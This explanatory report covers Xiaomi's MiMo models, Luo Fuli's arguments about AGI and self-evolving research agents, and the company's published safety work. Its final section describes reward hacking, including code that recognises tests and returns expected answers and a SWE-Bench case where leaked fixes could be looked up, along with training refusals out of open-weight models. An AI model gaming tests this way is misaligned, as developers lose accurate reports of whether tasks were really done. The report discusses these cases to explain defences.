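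The fall in rank is partly due to newer competitors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was seven points behind V2.6-Pro in September, and an updated version is now three points ahead. Second to fifth place are only three points apart, so small changes could reorder them. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model before Moonshot had released its weights. If the weights were still unavailable on 20 November, V2.6-Pro was fourth among the models people could download.

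### MiMo-V3

HySparse2, the technique behind the architecture that Luo announced for MiMo-V3, is meant to make long texts cheaper to process. In V2-Flash, the global layers account for more than 99 per cent of the cache on a text of maximum length, so they are the obvious place to look for savings, and narrowing the sliding window further would save almost nothing. Cheaper processing of long texts would also reduce the cost of runs like the one in September.

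Xiaomi does not appear to have released MiMo-V3. Guancha was still describing V2.6-Pro as the flagship on 20 November.

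## What Luo and Xiaomi's executives say about AGI and safety

Luo has named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as her goal since the day she announced her job at Xiaomi. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but researchers have no agreed test for it, and Luo and Xiaomi use it without a fixed definition. In the Chinese text of her 12 November 2025 post, which National Business Daily quotes, she wrote that the team was heading for "the AGI we have in mind" (我们心目中的AGI). The only hint of what this meant was her prediction that intelligence would move from language to the physical world. Xiaomi's Hugging Face page for the team is even vaguer, with "Challenge the AGI with deep thinking" among its slogans.

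### The argument from evolution

Luo gave her reasons five weeks later, in her speech of 17 December. Language models, she argued, practise a kind of evolution in reverse. DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi unveils MiMo-V2-Flash open-source model to enhance human-car-home ecosystem* and TMTPost both summarise the speech, and together they give an argument in four steps:

1. Living things could perceive the physical world and act in it long before any of them had language.
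2. Language models start with text, and have gained their abilities through more computing power and data.
3. As a result, they often lack an understanding of physical laws. They can solve olympiad problems or imitate Shakespeare, Luo said, "but fail to grasp basic concepts like gravity".
4. AGI depends on working out how the world operates, in a way that is consistent with physics and over time. AI must therefore learn to perceive, simulate and interact with real environments.

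The first two steps are broadly right, but the third doesn't follow from them. Language models learn from text by people who have bodies and have written a great deal about falling objects, so a model can learn much of physics second-hand. DIGITIMES reported that MiMo-V2-Flash, the model Luo was presenting, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 High on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes physics.

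Luo probably meant something narrower, such as predicting whether a stack of cups will fall when a robot pulls out the bottom one. Text is a poor source for this kind of knowledge because people rarely write down what everyone can see. This makes the narrower claim plausible, but the comparison with evolution adds little to it.

How much the fourth step requires depends on the missing definition. A system that could do every job people do at a computer might need only a modest sense of the physical world, while a system that could cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen would need a very good one.

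In an article that Peking University published in January 2026, Luo gave a different example. She said that a one-year-old who can't yet speak can understand its parents' emotions through eye contact, which the most advanced AI systems still can't do. The example is a good illustration of intelligence without language, but weaker evidence that a machine has to acquire its abilities in the same order as a child.

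### MiMo-Embodied

MiMo-Embodied, the November 2025 model for robots and self-driving cars, is the MiMo model that best fits the argument. Developers had mostly built separate models for the two, because robots handle objects indoors and cars have to interpret road scenes. In MiMo-Embodied, one network encodes images and video, and a small adapter converts the result for a language model, which does the reasoning.

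The developers began with MiMo-VL, the team's earlier image and video model, and trained it further in four stages, which Wallstreetcn describes:

1. robot tasks, such as planning a job or finding the part of an object to grasp
2. driving scenes, with several camera views and changes over time
3. worked examples with explicit reasoning, for problems such as assessing risk
4. reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct multiple-choice answers and for marking the right region of an image.

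Wallstreetcn reports that the model ranked first on all 29 benchmarks, 12 of them about driving. In its more detailed account, it calls the results on robot tasks only "competitive", with particular strengths in spatial understanding and in judging how objects can be used.

These results support the narrow version of Luo's claim, since a model trained on physical scenes became better at handling them. They fit less well with the argument from evolution, because the developers took a model that already had language and trained it on physical scenes afterwards. Luo criticised that order, but it worked here. Perhaps the order matters less than whether the model gets the data at all.

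The benchmarks cover only driving and robot tasks. They don't include the harder test of whether this training also improves a model's reasoning about other subjects, as one would expect if physical understanding is a foundation for general intelligence. The developers also left for later work a model that turns what it sees directly into a robot's actions.

The paper is only partial evidence of Luo's own priorities. She was a core author, but Chen Long, the chief scientist of Xiaomi's self-driving team, led the project.

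### Self-evolution and the two-year forecast

By March 2026 Luo was emphasising a different route to AGI. At a round table with the heads of the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and Zhipu, she said the most important development of the next year would be "self-evolution" (自进化). According to National Business Daily, she meant a strong model working inside an agent framework on problems with verifiable results. The model tries a solution, checks it, keeps what works and tries again. Luo predicted that within one to two years this would speed up scientific research exponentially, with AI exploring the unknown as top scientists do.

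This proposal depends mostly on being able to verify results quickly. A program can check a formal proof or time a piece of code in seconds, so a model can try thousands of variants overnight. A clinical trial takes years, even if a very capable model designed the drug. The prediction is therefore much stronger for mathematics and computing than for science as a whole.

Luo's optimism came partly from her team's experience with OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, an unsigned summary of a long interview with her, says she discovered it during the Lunar New Year holiday and spent $1,000 on the first day running it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. She then asked everyone on the team to exchange at least 100 messages a day with the agent. According to The Standard, she said three to four weeks of research now produced what had previously taken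 about 40 weeks. This is her own estimate, unsupported by any published measure of research output, and as an enthusiastic team leader she may have overestimated the gain. But even a much smaller gain would explain why self-evolution had begun to look close to her.

The Standard also reports that Luo predicted on a business podcast that AGI could arrive within two years, the only timeframe she has given for it. She put progress at about 20 per cent and expected it to reach 60 or 70 per cent by the end of 2026. The podcast was apparently Zhang Xiaojun's three-and-a-half-hour interview, which traeai's *138. 对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026) dates to 24 April. If so, the forecast runs to about April 2028.

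Taken literally, the percentages imply a gain of 40 to 50 points in the last eight months of 2026 and only 30 to 40 in the following sixteen. Progress would slow from five or six points a month to about two, which is odd because self-improving systems should be speeding it up by then. The last part could be much harder than the rest, but more likely she was giving a rough impression. The end of 2026 is less than a month away, and without a scale nobody can check whether AI has reached 60 per cent.

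Luo was more specific on 12 June, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. According to a post by the newspaper Huaxia Times, republished in Sina's *AI制造AI？* (2026), she said that self-evolving systems were approaching the research frontier. The best models, she said, could now solve abstract problems in addition to carrying out instructions. They still trailed the best researchers, mainly in forming hypotheses and in research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

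This statement is useful because it identifies what she thought models still lacked. The method she described in March, a loop of trying and checking, is least suited to teaching those abilities. A program can check an answer quickly, but it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

Two other panelists had reservations about the loop itself. An Bo, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, accepted that self-evolution was possible but thought it would rarely succeed in a closed environment while the AI was still weak. Zhu Jun, of Tsinghua University, argued from information theory that an evolving system needs new information from outside. A model that learns only from its own writing can reorganise what it knows, but it can't discover a compound's boiling point if nobody has measured it.

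Zhu's objection applies less to software, where running a program produces facts that the model did not have before. For everything else, he preferred to train a general model to about 60 per cent of the required ability and let it learn the rest from real-world feedback. That would connect Luo's two themes, because the physical world would supply what self-evolution needs, but Huaxia Times does not report her making the connection.

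In September, the team reportedly presented MiMo-V2.6 as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then do the same. An AI agent did grade many of V2.6's attempts during training, but grading is only one part of building a model. A better indication of progress will be how much V2.6 helps to design and train MiMo-V3.

### Whether her view changed

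Luo's view has broadened since 2025, and its emphasis has shifted. Agents were part of it from the start. In the December speech, she listed coding and tool use among the team's priorities and said that AI should progress from answering questions to completing tasks. She later claimed that such agents would improve themselves and that AGI might be two years away.

The models followed the same course. Xiaomi designed V2-Pro, its March 2026 flagship, for agents, and most of the apps that used it heavily during the anonymous Hunter Alpha test were programming tools. Coding tasks then dominated V2.6's reinforcement learning. Xiaomi still did some work related to the physical world, releasing MiMo-V2-Omni, which handles images, video and sound, alongside V2-Pro. But a separate team builds Xiaomi's robot models, and the flagships from Luo's team have mainly been for computer work.

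She may also have changed her mind about perception. In December she said that future agents would need to combine all the senses. According to the summary of her long interview, she doubts that an agent's main model needs this built in, because the agent can call on other models. The summary is too brief to show how far she developed this argument.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with Luo's earlier argument. If AGI requires an understanding of the physical world, AI has to gain that understanding by 2028, and robots usually learn more slowly than programs. Either Luo expects very fast progress there, or the AGI she had in mind in April depended less on understanding the physical world than the one she described in December.

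### Lei Jun and Lu Weibing

Xiaomi's other leaders talk mostly about products. At the APEC business summit on 17 November 2026, Lei Jun said that large models had advanced quickly over four years, but that there was not yet a "revolutionary" benchmark product in either phones or cars. He expected breakthroughs in the next few years. According to Guancha, he also said that AI still had limited practical uses despite enormous investment, and relatively few companies were making money from it.

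This is consistent with Luo's view, because a model can become far more capable before anyone builds a good product around it. But in December 2025 she had presented smart glasses and home appliances as natural places for the next generation of agents, and nearly a year later Xiaomi's head was still waiting for AI to transform phones or cars.

Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, has sounded closer to Luo. Wallstreetcn's *Post-95 "AI genius" Luo Fuli's debut* (2025) reports that by December 2025 he was describing the "deep integration of AI and the physical world" as the company's core direction, and that he said progress on models and applications had far exceeded expectations. This is a strategy for a company that sells devices, and he could support it without having any opinion about AGI.

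Sina's *用AI迭代AI* (6 September 2026) reports that Lei invested in a Tsinghua professor's work on using AI to improve AI. The headline names Lei, but Chinese business headlines often use a founder's name for an investment by his company or fund. Investors also back many ideas they think will probably fail, so the deal is poor evidence of what he expects.

### Public statements about risk

Luo's public criticism of current models has mostly been about reliability. In December she said that most users were still reluctant to trust models with truly complex tasks, and she described models' mistakes about physical laws as "embodied hallucinations". The press accounts of her remarks in March, April and June do not mention what might go wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Those accounts are very short, however, so she may well have discussed risk at length. The Standard covers the podcast in two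 paragraphs, and Huaxia Times gives her part of the June panel a single sentence.

Luo's case for open source also bears on safety. In the December speech she called it "the only way to achieve the popularization of AGI", according to Wallstreetcn. If AGI is as powerful as its name suggests, there is a good argument against leaving it to a few companies. But publishing a model's weights also gives them to people who want to do harm, and who can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Both considerations matter more as models become more capable, and Luo's reported remarks deal only with the first.

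### Safety tests and training

The closest thing to a safety test in the MiMo-Embodied work is its driving evaluation. The developers tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned route partly on whether the car would hit something, and then on Xiaomi's own driving data. These tests matter for a car maker, but they do not measure whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon.

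The report on the MiMo-V2-Flash language model lists safety among the areas for which the team trained a specialist teacher. It gives scores for abilities such as mathematics, coding, writing and web search but not for safety, so outsiders can't tell how well the safety training worked.

The team has published more about reward hacking, which happens when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model that is asked to repair a program and rewarded for passing tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, leaving the fault in place. The V2-Flash report describes a real example from SWE-Bench, the software-repair benchmark. Some test environments still contained the project's later history, so a model could look up the developers' fix. The team switched to corrected environments.

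For V2.6, the team relied on written marking criteria and the grading agent as well as tests. To see why this helps, consider a simplified example in which 4 of the 16 attempts at a task pass the tests, one of them by cheating. If only the tests count, each pass scores 1 and the average is 0.25. The cheating attempt is 0.75 above average, so training reinforces it as strongly as the three honest passes. If the grader detects the cheating and gives that attempt 0, the average falls to about 0.19 and training discourages the cheating.

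The defence depends on the grading agent. If the agent consistently misses some kind of exploit, the model can learn to use that one instead, and it has hundreds of thousands of attempts to find it.

Preventing reward hacking makes a model more likely to do what its developer wanted, which improves safety, especially for agents that work unsupervised. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the model does what a malicious user asks. A model that never cheats could even be more useful to an attacker, since its code would really work.

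The distinction matters for V2.6 because its training included some cybersecurity tasks. Cybersecurity skills help defenders find and repair weaknesses, but they also help attackers exploit them. With public weights, Xiaomi can't stop an attacker by blocking their account, as it could with a paid service.

A useful misuse test would measure how much the model helps people of different skill levels carry out an attack, compared with the tools they already have. Before running it, the testers should train away the model's refusals, as a determined attacker would. Coverage of V2.6 has focused on its cost, training and benchmark scores, and has not included results from such a test. Xiaomi may have run such tests privately, but people deciding whether to deploy the model can't take unpublished results into account.
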